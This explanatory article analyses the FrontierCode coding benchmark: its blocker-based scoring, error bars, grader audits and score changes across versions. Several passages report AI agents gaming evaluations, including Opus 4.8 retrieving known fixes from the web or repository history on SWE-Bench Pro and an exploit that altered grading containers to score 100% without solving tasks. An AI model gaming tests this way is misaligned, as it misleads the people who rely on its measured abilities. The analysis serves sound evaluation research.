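Cognition has not said how many blockers a typical task has, but version 2.0 has 43% more of them, roughly the increase from ten to fourteen. The table also suggests why scores can rise quickly. If an agent's pass rate on each blocker improves from 90% to 95%, it passes a ten-blocker task 1.7 times as often.

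Real blockers are correlated, since a patch that crashes may fail five of them at once. If patches have a 95% chance of meeting each of ten blockers, about 60% would pass all ten if the blockers were independent, but 95% would if the blockers always passed or failed together. The number of blockers is therefore only a rough guide to how strict a task is. A maintainer could put ten hidden tests into one blocker or spread them over ten, and the same patches would pass.

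Very different weaknesses can also lead to similar pass rates. An agent that meets nine blockers 99% of the time and a tenth only half the time passes about 46% of its attempts, close to the 49% of an agent that is slightly unreliable on fourteen. The first agent's main problem is a single blocker, which an extra line in the prompt might fix. A commenter who runs an automated coding system asked in the Hacker News discussion of the launch whether models lose points mostly on correctness or on convention, since that would tell him what to strengthen. Lu and colleagues report overall scores and pass rates but don't break them down by axis.

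### Where the points go

The two published metrics allow a rougher breakdown of the score. Failed attempts add nothing to it, so it equals the pass rate multiplied by the average score of the passing attempts. In the invented task, that is 60% × 90% = 54%.

Cognition (2026) reported on X that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6% on the 150 Extended tasks. Dividing the score by the pass rate gives about 93%, the average score of an attempt that met every blocker.

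This assumes both figures come from the same runs. Cognition may instead have picked the best reasoning effort separately for each metric. If so, the runs behind the 53.8% figure had a pass rate of at most 57.6%, and their passing attempts averaged at least 93%.

Most of the points Sonnet 5 lost were due to unmet blockers. If its passing attempts had also met every non-blocker, its score would have risen by 3.8 points, to 57.6%. If its failed attempts had met their blockers and otherwise done as well as the passing ones, the score would have risen by almost 40 points, to about 93%.

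The pattern also holds for the hardest tasks. Digital Applied (2026) takes its Diamond figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which reports the company's tests of the model. The figures all come from one effort setting, "xhigh", which makes a mismatch between score and pass rate less likely.

| Model | Set | Score | Pass rate | Average score of passing attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
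| Claude Sonnet 5 | Extended | 53.8% | 57.6% | about 93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Diamond | 29.3% | 30.2% | about 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Diamond | 13.4% | 14.5% | about 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | Diamond | 5.7% | 6.4% | about 89% |

The last column is a poor measure of which model writes the tidiest code, because each model passed a different set of tasks. It also depends on the unpublished weights. Sonnet 5's 93% means its passing attempts earned about 87% of the non-blocker weight if blockers hold half the total weight, but only 67% if blockers hold 80%.

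In practice, the score is the pass rate with a small deduction. Non-blockers can change the order of two models only if the models have similar pass rates. Code quality has a large effect on the score only where a maintainer has made it a blocker.

### Five attempts at every setting

The published score is a model's average over five attempts per task at the reasoning effort level where it scores best. Finding that level for a model with five levels takes 3,750 attempts on the 150 Extended tasks. Cognition also shows each model at its best level in version 2.0.

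Epoch AI calls this averaging "mean@5". It differs from pass@5, which usually means the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in five tries. On the invented task, the agent's pass@5 would be 100% and its pass rate 60%. One of the benchmark's outside contributors loosely described the reported numbers as pass@5 on Hacker News, but the launch post describes an average.

The commenters there objected to this way of reporting mainly because the charts had no error bars, picking the best of several settings might favor some models, and the models used very different amounts of computation and ran in different harnesses.

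### The missing error bars

One commenter asked why the charts had no error bars when Diamond has only 50 tasks. The contributor answered that each task has 20 to 40 criteria. He or she added that reasonable confidence intervals would take 50 or more runs, and that other benchmarks don't do that many either.

Using many criteria and repeating runs do not make up for the small number of tasks. All of a task's criteria apply to the same patch, and one failed blocker cancels the rest, so 50 tasks with 30 criteria each provide far fewer than 1,500 independent observations. More runs reduce the effect of chance in individual attempts, but not in which tasks the maintainers happened to write.

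That second kind of luck can be large. Opus 4.8 averaged 13.4% on Diamond. Its results vary most from task to task if it gets full marks on 13.4% of the tasks every time and zero on the others every time. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, is then:

```
√(0.134 × 0.866 / 50) = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points
```

A 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 4% to 23%. If the tasks are more alike in difficulty, the error is smaller and extra runs reduce it further. The table compares three possibilities, all with an average of 13.4%. For simplicity, it treats every pass as full marks.

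| How the successes might be spread over the 50 tasks | Standard error with 5 attempts per task | Standard error with 50 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves every task in 13.4% of attempts | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| It solves about a quarter of the tasks half the time and the others never | 3.5 points | 3.2 points |
| It solves 13.4% of the tasks every time and the others never | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |

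Opus 4.8's consistent choice on the `LOG_WARNING` task suggests that, on at least some tasks, a model passes on nearly every run or almost none. If so, running the benchmark 50 times instead of 5 would cost ten times as much and make the score hardly more certain.

These errors apply when estimating how the model would do on another 50 tasks of the same kind. If only these 50 tasks matter, the choice of tasks adds no error, and chance variation between attempts adds at most about 2.2 points.

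The error is somewhat smaller on the larger sets, where the same formula gives a maximum of 4.7 points on Main and 4.1 on Extended. It is also a much smaller fraction of Opus 4.8's score, because the model scores much higher on those sets.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves, because every model faces the same tasks. If the maintainers wrote an unusually hard set of tasks, all the scores would fall, but the differences between them would change less.

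Suppose one model reliably solves seven of the 50 tasks and another reliably solves three, a difference of 8 points. If they had been tested on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.9 points. If they were tested on the same tasks, and the three are among the seven, the models differ on only four tasks and the standard error falls to about 3.8 points.

Four tasks are still weak evidence. If the models were equally likely to win each task on which they differ, the same model would win all four one time in eight. The invented numbers are close to the launch results on Diamond, where Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Opus also led on Main and Extended, which makes its Diamond lead more believable, though all three sets include the Diamond tasks.

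Smaller leads deserve more doubt. Cognition's *Claude Sonnet 5 is now available in Devin* (2026) announced that Sonnet 5 outperforms Opus 4.8 on FrontierCode. On Extended, the scores are 53.8% and 51.8%, a difference equivalent to three of the 150 tasks. Even if Cognition reran both models on the same tasks, chance variation between attempts could give that difference a standard error of up to 2.6 points. Cognition warned that the relative rankings might change slightly, but the warning concerned upcoming adjustments to the benchmark, not chance.

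### Picking the best setting

Another commenter asked whether reporting only the best setting favors models with more settings. It does when results depend partly on luck, because a model with five settings has more chances at a lucky high average than a model with two.

The size of the advantage depends on the noise from individual attempts, which is at most 2.2 points on Diamond. At that maximum, if all of a model's settings are equally good, the best of five will score about 2.5 points too high on average, and the best of two about 1.2 points too high. The real effect is probably smaller, since settings usually differ and the noise is probably below its maximum.

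A commenter noticed that Opus 4.8 scored 8.2% at low effort and 5.9% at medium in the launch charts. Less thinking may have worked better, but if these are Diamond scores, a gap of that size could also be chance.

The contributor replied that he had charted the data in many ways and found no meaningful bias in the ranking, and half-jokingly asked readers to trust him. He noted that the launch post breaks down the results by effort level, so readers can compare the settings. Cognition could remove the problem by choosing the setting with one set of runs and measuring the score with a fresh set.

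### Unequal effort and different harnesses

The longest complaint was about tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that largely determine its cost. The effort labels have no common scale, so one company's "medium" may involve several times as much thinking as another's. The commenter read from one launch chart that GPT-5.5 scored 44.7% with 21,000 tokens and Opus 4.8 scored 49.9% with 75,000, so Opus scored 5.2 points higher with about 3.6 times as many tokens. The commenter guessed that GPT-5.5 would overtake Opus if it used as many tokens.

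The guess is hard to assess, because running GPT-5.5 four times produces four patches, and someone or something would still have to pick the best one without seeing the criteria. But the complaint about the headline number is fair, since a ranking by score alone favors a model that spends far more for a slightly better result. Another commenter suggested plotting each model's score against its tokens or cost and judging the whole curve.

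The contributor answered that the launch post already had such charts, directly below the bar chart, and that many people only take in a single number. Lu and colleagues also write that GPT-5.5 uses up to four times fewer tokens than Opus 4.8 and offers a better balance of cost and performance. For version 2.0, Cognition plots the score against the average dollar cost of an attempt, based on each model's API list prices. Dollar costs are easier to compare across companies than token counts, but they change whenever a company changes its prices.

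The contributor said that the launch scores came from running each model in its own company's harness, such as Codex for GPT models and Claude Code for Opus. A commenter had suggested that models do best with the tools they trained on. The contributor thought people overstate this advantage and said that each model sometimes does better in another company's harness. Someone else asked which harness was used for MiniMax, a model developer that had not released one.

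Using each company's own harness is useful because it tests what many customers use. To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, Cognition would also have to run several models in one shared harness, as in SWE-bench's "Bash Only" view.

### FrontierCode beside SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro

These rules make it misleading to compare a FrontierCode score directly with a score from an older benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a move to SWE-Bench Pro because SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks or solutions were in models' training data. OpenAI later noted that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro in eight months. FrontierCode gives models less guidance and has more ways to fail a working patch, so a model that scores 80% on SWE-Bench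 Pro and 50% on FrontierCode has not necessarily faced harder programming problems on FrontierCode.

| | SWE-bench | SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | A program collects merged PRs from public Python projects | A program collects changes from the histories of public and private repositories | Maintainers choose tasks by hand from chains of PRs and freeform requests |
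| What the agent reads | The text of the issue | The problem, a list of requirements and the names that the tests expect | A short request and the project's guidelines on tests, lint and style |
| What the grader checks | The new behavior works and the selected old tests still pass | The same | Behavior, existing features, build and lint, the agent's own tests, scope and code quality |
| Who or what decides | Tests | Tests | Tests, shell commands, limits on the patch and a language model |
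| Verdict on one attempt | Resolved or not | Resolved or not | Zero if any blocker fails, otherwise the weighted share of criteria met |
| Published result | Share of tasks resolved | Share of tasks resolved | Average score over five attempts at the best effort setting, with a separate pass rate |
| A patch that works but is badly written | Full credit | Full credit | Loses points, or gets zero if the fault is a blocker |

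## How the grading itself is tested for errors

One wrong verdict on a blocker can reduce a good patch's score to zero, so FrontierCode's scores are only as reliable as its criteria. Cognition's launch post describes in some detail how task authors and reviewers test the criteria. Cognition also claims a far lower error rate than SWE-Bench Pro's, but gives little evidence for this.

### Why a rubric is harder to check than a test

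A reviewer can check a test by judging patches one at a time as right or wrong and comparing each judgment with the test's result. If a wrong patch passes, the reviewer strengthens the test.

A rubric also has to rank patches correctly. Lu and colleagues point out that two working solutions can differ on every criterion, so reviewers must compare a group of solutions and check that the better ones score higher. Suppose two agents fix `initials`. One uses `split()` but gives its test an unhelpful name, `test_1`. The other writes a thirty-line loop and names its test well. Most maintainers would prefer the first patch. But if the rubric gives two points for the test's name and one for using Python's own tools, the second patch scores higher, even though the grader judged every criterion correctly. Reviewers would have to compare the two patches to find this error in the weights.

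Mistakes in the weights distort FrontierCode's scores less than mistakes in the blockers do, and reviewers can check blockers one patch at a time.

### How authors and reviewers test a task

Each task's author first writes down the reason for every criterion. Lu and colleagues do not publish these notes, but they explain the blocker in the `LOG_WARNING` task. Opus 4.8's version works only as long as `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` write to the same place, and a later change could send them to different places. When the reason is written down, a reviewer can accept it but still question whether it justifies a blocker.

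Next comes what Cognition calls the hack report, in which the author attacks the rubric from two sides. First the author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete patch. Then the author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution and checks that it passes. For `initials`, the attempts might look like this:

| Patch the author tries | Correct verdict | Likely fault if the verdict is wrong |
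|---|---|---|
| Replaces each double space with a single one | fail | No test has three spaces in a row |
| Returns "AL" for any name that starts with "Ada" | fail | The tests use too few names |
| Splits the name with a regular expression (a text pattern) | pass | A criterion insists on `split()` |
| Puts the splitting step in a small helper above `initials` | pass | The scope check is too narrow |

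Cognition also has Devin look for ways to cheat, which helps because authors can overlook gaps in their own work. Some gaps are unrelated to the task. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatic graders, mentions an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. It worked because the graders ran their tests in a container that the agent or its patch could alter. Lu and colleagues do not say whether FrontierCode's grader uses a fresh container.

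For the hack report, finding good patches that the grading rejects is harder than finding bad patches that it accepts. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) explains that a wrong patch that passes proves a test is weak, but a failing patch doesn't by itself prove a test is faulty, because the patch may be wrong. Someone has to compare the patch with the request, and FrontierCode's requests are short enough that people can disagree about what they require. The task author also knows the criteria, so their alternative solution may be less unusual than one from an agent that has never seen them.

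Loosening a criterion that is too strict can also let bad patches through. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen tests in SWE-bench Verified that two language models had flagged as too strict. Of 2,186 patches that had failed, 61% then passed. When they made it loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and some of those may well have been wrong. An author who relaxes a FrontierCode criterion should therefore test the bad patches against it again, but Lu and colleagues do not say whether authors do this.

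To test whether a task's rubric can tell a mediocre patch from a good one, the task's author writes four different solutions aimed at scores between 0 and 100%. Intermediate scores are harder to produce because a patch that fails any blocker scores zero. If blockers hold 70% of a task's weight, no patch can score between 0 and 70%. Either blockers usually hold less weight than that, or authors calibrate using the weighted share of criteria passed before applying the zero, or the four scores are unevenly spread. Because the same person writes the solutions and sets the weights, calibration also cannot show whether another maintainer would rank the four solutions in the same order.

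Each author belongs to a small group with an experienced lead, who reviews the whole task and works through several rounds of changes with the author. A Cognition researcher then does a final review with both of them. For a random subset of tasks, researchers also write their own solutions, which is the stage most similar to what an agent faces. Reviewers can send a task back at any point, and most tasks go through several revisions.

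This process is demanding, but Cognition does not publish how many patches the authors tried or how many faults they found. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives such counts for a similar benchmark of 100 tasks from the freelancing company Toptal. The benchmark's graders must correctly classify valid alternative solutions on 35 tasks, cheating patches on 30, and lazy or empty patches on 42. One weakness is that 65 tasks have no alternative solution to test the graders against. If every FrontierCode author followed the process, Cognition's checks were more thorough, but outsiders cannot verify whether they all did.

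ExpertCrowd-SWE also limits the harm from a wrong verdict. A failed blocker caps the score, for example at 60%, and only a few conditions, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, can reduce it to zero.

### Audits by people and agents in version 2.0

The stricter audits for version 2.0 can catch faults that the earlier stages miss, such as the security hole that one of Cognition's AI agents found in a project's own code. Checking that the reference solution gets full marks would not reveal such a hole, because an author who trusts the solution may write tests that ignore the flaw or even require it. A safer patch could then fail. The risk is greater in version 2.0 because it adds security tasks where small details decide whether an attack works.

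A grading error can easily be mistaken for a model's failure. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own graders, 24 of which caused good work to be rejected. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. They suggest suspecting the benchmark whenever several separately written solutions agree with each other but not with the reference.

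By that rule, the `LOG_WARNING` blocker should be rechecked, since Opus 4.8 consistently writes the code it rejects. This is only weak evidence against the blocker, because one model can repeat the same mistake across attempts. Andrew He, Cognition's C++ expert, reviewed the models' behavior on this task, and the blocker remained in place.

Difficult, private benchmarks can contain many errors even when specialists have worked on them. Only 12 of the 338 problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, are public. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI could disclose that figure without publishing the private ones.

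### What the 81% claim means

Lu and colleagues state their main accuracy claim in two ways. Near the top of the launch post, they say FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. Further down, they say it has 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", counting both false positives and false negatives. In a post on X, Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, put the reduction in false positives at about 80%.

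The difference matters because SWE-Bench Pro seems to produce more false negatives than false positives. Datacurve drew 30 random tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and its own DeepSWE, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether the patches solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-Bench Pro accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The table applies Cognition's 81% to those rates, although Cognition may have measured different rates.

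| | SWE-Bench Pro, as measured by Datacurve | FrontierCode, if the 81% covers only false positives | FrontierCode, if both rates are 81% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 8.5% | about 1.6% | about 1.6% |
| False negatives | 24% | unknown | about 4.6% |

If the claim covers only false positives, it leaves out the error that every extra blocker makes more likely.

It is also unclear which benchmarks the second version of the claim refers to. Datacurve put DeepSWE's error rates at 0.3% and 1.1%. An 81% reduction from those rates would leave almost no errors, so "other leading benchmarks" probably does not include DeepSWE, unless Cognition measured very different rates for it.

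The launch post has a chart of both error rates by benchmark, based on agents' attempts. In the text, Cognition does not say how many attempts it examined, who or what labeled them, or whether anyone outside the company checked the labels. It also doesn't define the rates precisely, and the definition could account for much of the improvement. A false positive rate can mean the share of bad patches that pass, or the share of all attempts that are bad but pass. The second rate tends to be lower on a hard benchmark because fewer attempts pass. Suppose that a tenth of the accepted patches are bad on each of two benchmarks. If 60% of attempts pass on one and 15% on the other, false positives make up 6% of attempts on the first and 1.5% on the second, a 75% reduction without any improvement in the grading.

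The labels also depend on what counts as a good patch. Lu and colleagues define a false negative as a penalty for a correct solution. Opus 4.8's `LOG_WARNING` patch prints the right text in the right place, so a labeler who considers only behavior would count its score of zero as a false negative, while one who asks whether the maintainer would merge it might call the score correct. If labelers applied the merge standard to SWE-Bench Pro, every working but untidy patch that passes would count as a false positive, although that benchmark was not designed to grade tidiness.

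A grader with a very low error rate can still pass incomplete patches. Zhang and colleagues call DeepSWE's graders the strongest official ones they examined. They took the reference patches, removed one block of changes at a time, and graded what was left. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still got full marks. Datacurve's 0.3% error rate covers patches that agents actually wrote, so the two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues looked for any bad patch that could pass, and a model trained to maximize its score might also find one.

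This check was possible because DeepSWE is public. Cognition could run it on FrontierCode and publish the number of tasks that failed without revealing the tasks. Mercor (2026) has done something similar for the grader of its APEX-Agents benchmark. Its researchers labeled 1,407 rubric items by hand and set aside 354 for testing. They report that a new grader was better at catching agents that list many answers in the hope that one is right, but the false negative rate rose from 5.3% to 8.0%.

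Cognition does not appear to have published more detail on the 81% figure. Epoch AI takes its version 1.1 results from Cognition's leaderboard, so those results are not an independent check. The 81% figure dates from version 1.0, and version 2.0 has different tasks and more blockers.

### OpenAI's audits of the older benchmarks

SWE-Bench Pro does not set a high standard for accurate grading. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of its 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways:

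| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Who examined each task | Several runs of agents built on Codex, which could run tests in the repository | Five experienced software engineers |
| How they reached a verdict | A researcher read the agents' summaries and decided | Each engineer formed a view before consulting the filter's analysis, and disagreements went to further review |
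| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) | 249 (34.1%) |

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which give little help in finding tests that let bad patches through. The two reviews also differed most on this kind of fault, which engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

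Aggarwal and Hu provide some independent support. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol compare what an agent reads with what the tests require. Both models flagged 258 of the 731 tasks (35%) for overly strict tests. More than half of those cases were mild, such as a test that accepts only one of several sensible orderings.

After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, which it had made only five months earlier when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified. It had abandoned Verified after having at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 runs. In 35.5% of those tasks, the tests required one particular implementation, and in another 18.8%, they checked behavior that the task description did not mention. For example, one task described a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests came from a PR that fixed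 three.

Such faults can go unnoticed when models pass a task by recalling their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled it from the project's release history. FrontierCode's repositories are public too, so a pass on one of its tasks does not prove that the prompt was clear.

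### Which faults could recur in FrontierCode

OpenAI sorted the faults in SWE-Bench Pro into four kinds. FrontierCode has some protection against each of them:

| Fault | What FrontierCode does about it | How it could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the prompt leaves open | Authors try a valid alternative solution, and a language model adapts some tests to the patch | An agent chooses a design that the author did not think of, or exceeds a tight scope limit |
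| The prompt omits a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer | Reviewers check the instructions, and researchers solve a random subset of tasks | A preference seems obvious to the maintainer but is not visible in the code |
| Tests miss part of the request, so incomplete patches pass | Authors and Devin try to pass with bad patches | Nobody tries the particular shortcut that an agent later takes |
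| The prompt points to the wrong behavior or contradicts the tests | Maintainers write the prompts, and version 2.0 adds stricter audits | The author knows what the prompt is supposed to mean and misses another reading |

FrontierCode is probably best protected against tests that miss part of the request, because the hack report is meant first to find bad patches that pass. Requirements missing from the instructions are a greater risk, because FrontierCode expects agents to infer so much. OpenAI's reviewers had the same difficulty telling whether instructions had a true gap or an ambiguity that an agent could resolve by studying nearby code. This is hard to judge for someone who already knows the answer, so the researchers' unpublished results on the tasks they solved themselves would be especially useful evidence.

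Any remaining errors may be concentrated in the hardest tasks, because a task looks hard if its grading rejects good patches. On SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 5% of the tasks that nearly all the top submissions solved and 85% of those that none solved. If Cognition chose FrontierCode's Diamond tasks by how often models failed them, Diamond could have a much higher false negative rate than the full set of 150 tasks, and Opus 4.8's 13.4% score on Diamond would reflect some good patches that were wrongly rejected. Separate error rates for Diamond, Main and Extended would show whether this is a problem.

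## What versions 1.1 and 2.0 changed, and how models score

Cognition released three versions of FrontierCode in less than five months. The same model can score very differently on each, so a score means little unless you know which version and set of tasks it comes from.

### The first results, June 2026

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led on all three sets of version 1.0, scoring 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. Lu and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 came second on Diamond with 6.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came third with 4.7%. Kimi K2.6, the best open-source model, scored 3.8%, less than half a task behind Gemini.

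Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook Opus 4.8 within two weeks. *AI Benchmark Update* (2026), a news summary dated 20 June, gives it 29.3% on Diamond and 46.3% on Main, and says it reportedly beat every other model even at medium effort. Fable 5 improved most on the hardest tasks, scoring about 16 points higher than Opus 4.8 on Diamond. On the 50 tasks in Main but not in Diamond, it led by only about 8 points, with about 63% to Opus 4.8's 55%, as calculated from each model's Main and Diamond scores.

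### The internet rule in version 1.1

Version 1.1 lets agents use the internet but, as Epoch AI explains, gives a zero to runs flagged for looking up the solution. An agent fixing the `initials` bug could presumably read Python's documentation on `split()`, but it would get a zero if it were flagged for opening the merged PR on GitHub.

Blocking internet access would be easier to enforce, but programmers routinely read documentation and search for error messages, so a benchmark of realistic work has reason to allow it. The drawback is that someone or something has to judge each case. A run that followed the rules loses all its credit if it is wrongly flagged, just as it does if it is wrongly failed on a blocker.

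Older benchmarks show how much the rule could matter. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the coding-tool company Cursor, found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro came from retrieving a known fix. Reward hacking means earning a good grade without doing the work the grade should reflect. Usually the agent found the merged PR or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9% of runs, it found the fix in the later history of the repository it had received.

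When Cursor blocked both routes, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) warns of the same two routes in its own evaluation of SWE-Bench Pro.

Lookups can also distort comparisons between models, because some models rely on them more than others. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which extends SWE-bench to more programming languages, Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 11.1 points when both ran at the "xhigh" effort setting with open access. The lead fell to 6.3 points with restricted access, so more than two-fifths of it had come from access to the answers.

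### A zero is harsher than a locked door

Cursor blocked the lookups, whereas FrontierCode 1.1 allows access and gives a zero to runs that misuse it. Cursor's figures make it possible to estimate how different the results of the two policies could be:

| Treatment of lookups on SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.8's score |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 87.1% |
| Block them, so the agent has to write its own fix | 73.0% |
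| Allow access, but give a zero to every run that retrieved the fix | about 32% |

The last figure is 37% of 87.1%, where 37% is the share of successes in which Opus 4.8 did not retrieve the fix. The difference between 32% and 73% shows that Opus 4.8 could solve most of these tasks by itself but looked up the answer anyway. A zero is fair if the question is whether the agent did the work, but it can greatly understate what the agent can do.

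The effect on FrontierCode is probably smaller. Many of its reference solutions differ from the project's own PR, so a copied PR may fail a blocker. Freeform requests may have no PR to copy. An agent that knows the rule may also not look.

A rule about the internet does not cover a fix that is already in the agent's copy of the repository. The guidelines for the jsonschema task state that the agent is on the correct base commit and must not start from `master`, `main` or any other branch. If its copy includes those branches, it may also include the later code. Jain notes that SWE-bench now removes future commits from its environments. Lu and colleagues do not say whether FrontierCode did the same.

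### Higher scores on a stricter version

The internet rule can only lower a score, but in July Pan and colleagues reported that Opus 4.8 scored 46.5% on Main in version 1.1, 12.2 points higher than in version 1.0. The revision raised Opus 4.8's score by about as much as Fable 5's lead over it in version 1.0.

Version 1.1 must have changed more than the internet rule. According to Epoch AI's summary, Main and Extended are the same size as before, but there is no longer a Diamond set. Epoch AI refers readers to Cognition's post on version 1.1 for the full revision.

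One possible cause is that Cognition corrected or relaxed some blockers. If that explains most of the rise, version 1.0 rejected many patches that Cognition later considered good, which would cast doubt on the launch claim of few misclassification errors.

A better harness could also have helped. CAIS found that GPT models consistently did better in OpenAI's Codex than in a basic command-line harness, with gaps from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5. The harness seems to matter less for newer models, though, and Lu and colleagues had already published each model's best result across its effort settings.

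A third possibility is that the two numbers measure different things, since Pan and colleagues' table is headed "Pass rate", but that table probably reports scores. A pass rate is usually a few points higher than the corresponding score, yet SWE-1.7 has 42.3% in that table and 42.0% in Cognition's September table. The September figures for SWE-2, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra reappear unchanged in October, when Cognition labels them as scores.

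### Scores on version 1.1, July to October

Because three of Cognition's posts report results on version 1.1 Main, it is the best source for comparing successive models:

| Model family | Scores on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.7: 38.5%; Opus 4.8: 46.5%; Opus 5.5: 54.6% |
| GPT | GPT-5.5: 43.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 47.5%; GPT-6 Astra: 53.3% |
| Grok | Grok 4.6: 48.0%; Grok 4.7: 47.6% |
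| Kimi | K2.7 Code: 30.1%; K3: 44.2% |
| Cognition's SWE models | SWE-1.6: 9.4%; SWE-1.7: 42.3%; SWE-2: 50.0% |

Each new Opus model gained about 8 points. Kimi gained 14 points in one step and Cognition's models gained more than 40 in two, narrowing the gap to the leaders. Grok 4.7 scored 0.4 points below its predecessor, but that difference is less than half of one task and too small to show which model is better.

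Cognition designs both the benchmark and the training of its own models, so those models need a closer look. Pan and colleagues write that Cognition developed principles for good software engineering first in FrontierCode and then in training SWE-1.7. SWE-1.7 started from Kimi K2.7, and the training added 12.2 points on FrontierCode, compared with 8.8 on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual.

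SWE-1.7 also does much better on FrontierCode than its results elsewhere would suggest. It trails Grok 4.6 by 6 points on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, but by about 30 points on DeepSWE (37.7% against 67.5%), which grades only what the code does. SWE-1.7 may have learned to write tidier, more conventional code, which is what FrontierCode is supposed to reward. It may also have learned habits that suit Cognition's criteria in particular. Either explanation would fit these scores.

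SWE-2, by contrast, improved by similar amounts on FrontierCode and other benchmarks. It started from Kimi K3, and Cognition's training added 5.8 points on FrontierCode, 4.5 on DeepSWE, 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 5.8 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If the training favored FrontierCode, the effect was small.

By October, six of the eight models that Cognition compared had scores between 43.9% and 50.0% on version 1.1 Main. That range amounts to about six tasks, so it is hard to rank these models with confidence.

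### What changed in version 2.0

Version 2.0, released on 27 October 2026, has 132 tasks instead of 150, drawn from 55% more repositories. If that increase is measured from the original 36 repositories, there are now about 56, averaging 2.4 tasks each instead of 4.2. Each project's habits therefore have less influence on the overall score. Cognition still says "more than 20" developers wrote the tasks, so the variety of judges may not have grown as much as the variety of projects.

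The tasks also need larger patches, and the codebases are 25% larger than in version 1.1. An agent has to search more code to find every relevant place, and it has more chances to make a mistake while editing.

In the new security and performance tasks, code can look finished and give the right answer on ordinary inputs while the actual problem remains.

Finally, tasks have 43% more blockers. Cognition says these describe the correctness and design requirements more specifically, and it especially emphasizes what it calls thoroughness.

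### Thoroughness

When Cognition's researchers classified their criteria, they noticed a group that concerned thoroughness. These criteria require correct behavior that the prompt does not mention but an agent can infer from the instructions and existing code. They catch patches that superficially address the request but leave or introduce a serious fault.

In one of Cognition's examples, the prompt describes a bug in one code path (a route through the program's code), and a thorough agent also fixes the same bug in a sibling path, as with `initials` and `sort_name` in the address book.

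Someone might also have copied the faulty line from `initials` into a function that prints name badges:

```python
# badges.py
def badge(name, company):
    pieces = name.split(" ")
    letters = "".join(piece[0] for piece in pieces)
    return letters + " / " + company
```

A user reports that the contact page crashes when "Ada Lovelace" has two spaces between the words. The contact page calls `initials`, so an agent that fixes only that function has done what the user asked. But the program will crash again when somebody prints a badge for the same contact.

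Searching the code for `split(" ")` would reveal the second copy. The agent could fix the line there too, or remove the duplication by having `badge` call `initials`. A hidden test could enforce the criterion by printing a badge for a name with two spaces. It would accept either fix because it checks only the badge.

The task's author has to write a scope check that allows this repair and decide which further changes go too far. The badge has the same fault as the contact page, which is a good reason to fix it, but an agent that also redesigned the badge would be changing something that works.

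In version 1.0, Cognition described good scope mainly as restraint, with a patch touching "only what it needs to". In version 2.0, it still expects reasonable choices about scope, but says it also measures "interpreting and expanding on a user's initial prompt". It wants an agent to "account for the user's blind spots" and finish without repeated corrections. An agent can therefore lose all its credit for doing either too little or too much.

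### Eight models on both versions

Cognition published scores on both versions for eight models. Only the version 1.1 scores on Main, the harder two-thirds of that version, can be matched with Cognition's September table.

| Model | Version 1.1 Main | Version 2.0 | Points lost | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 | 80% |
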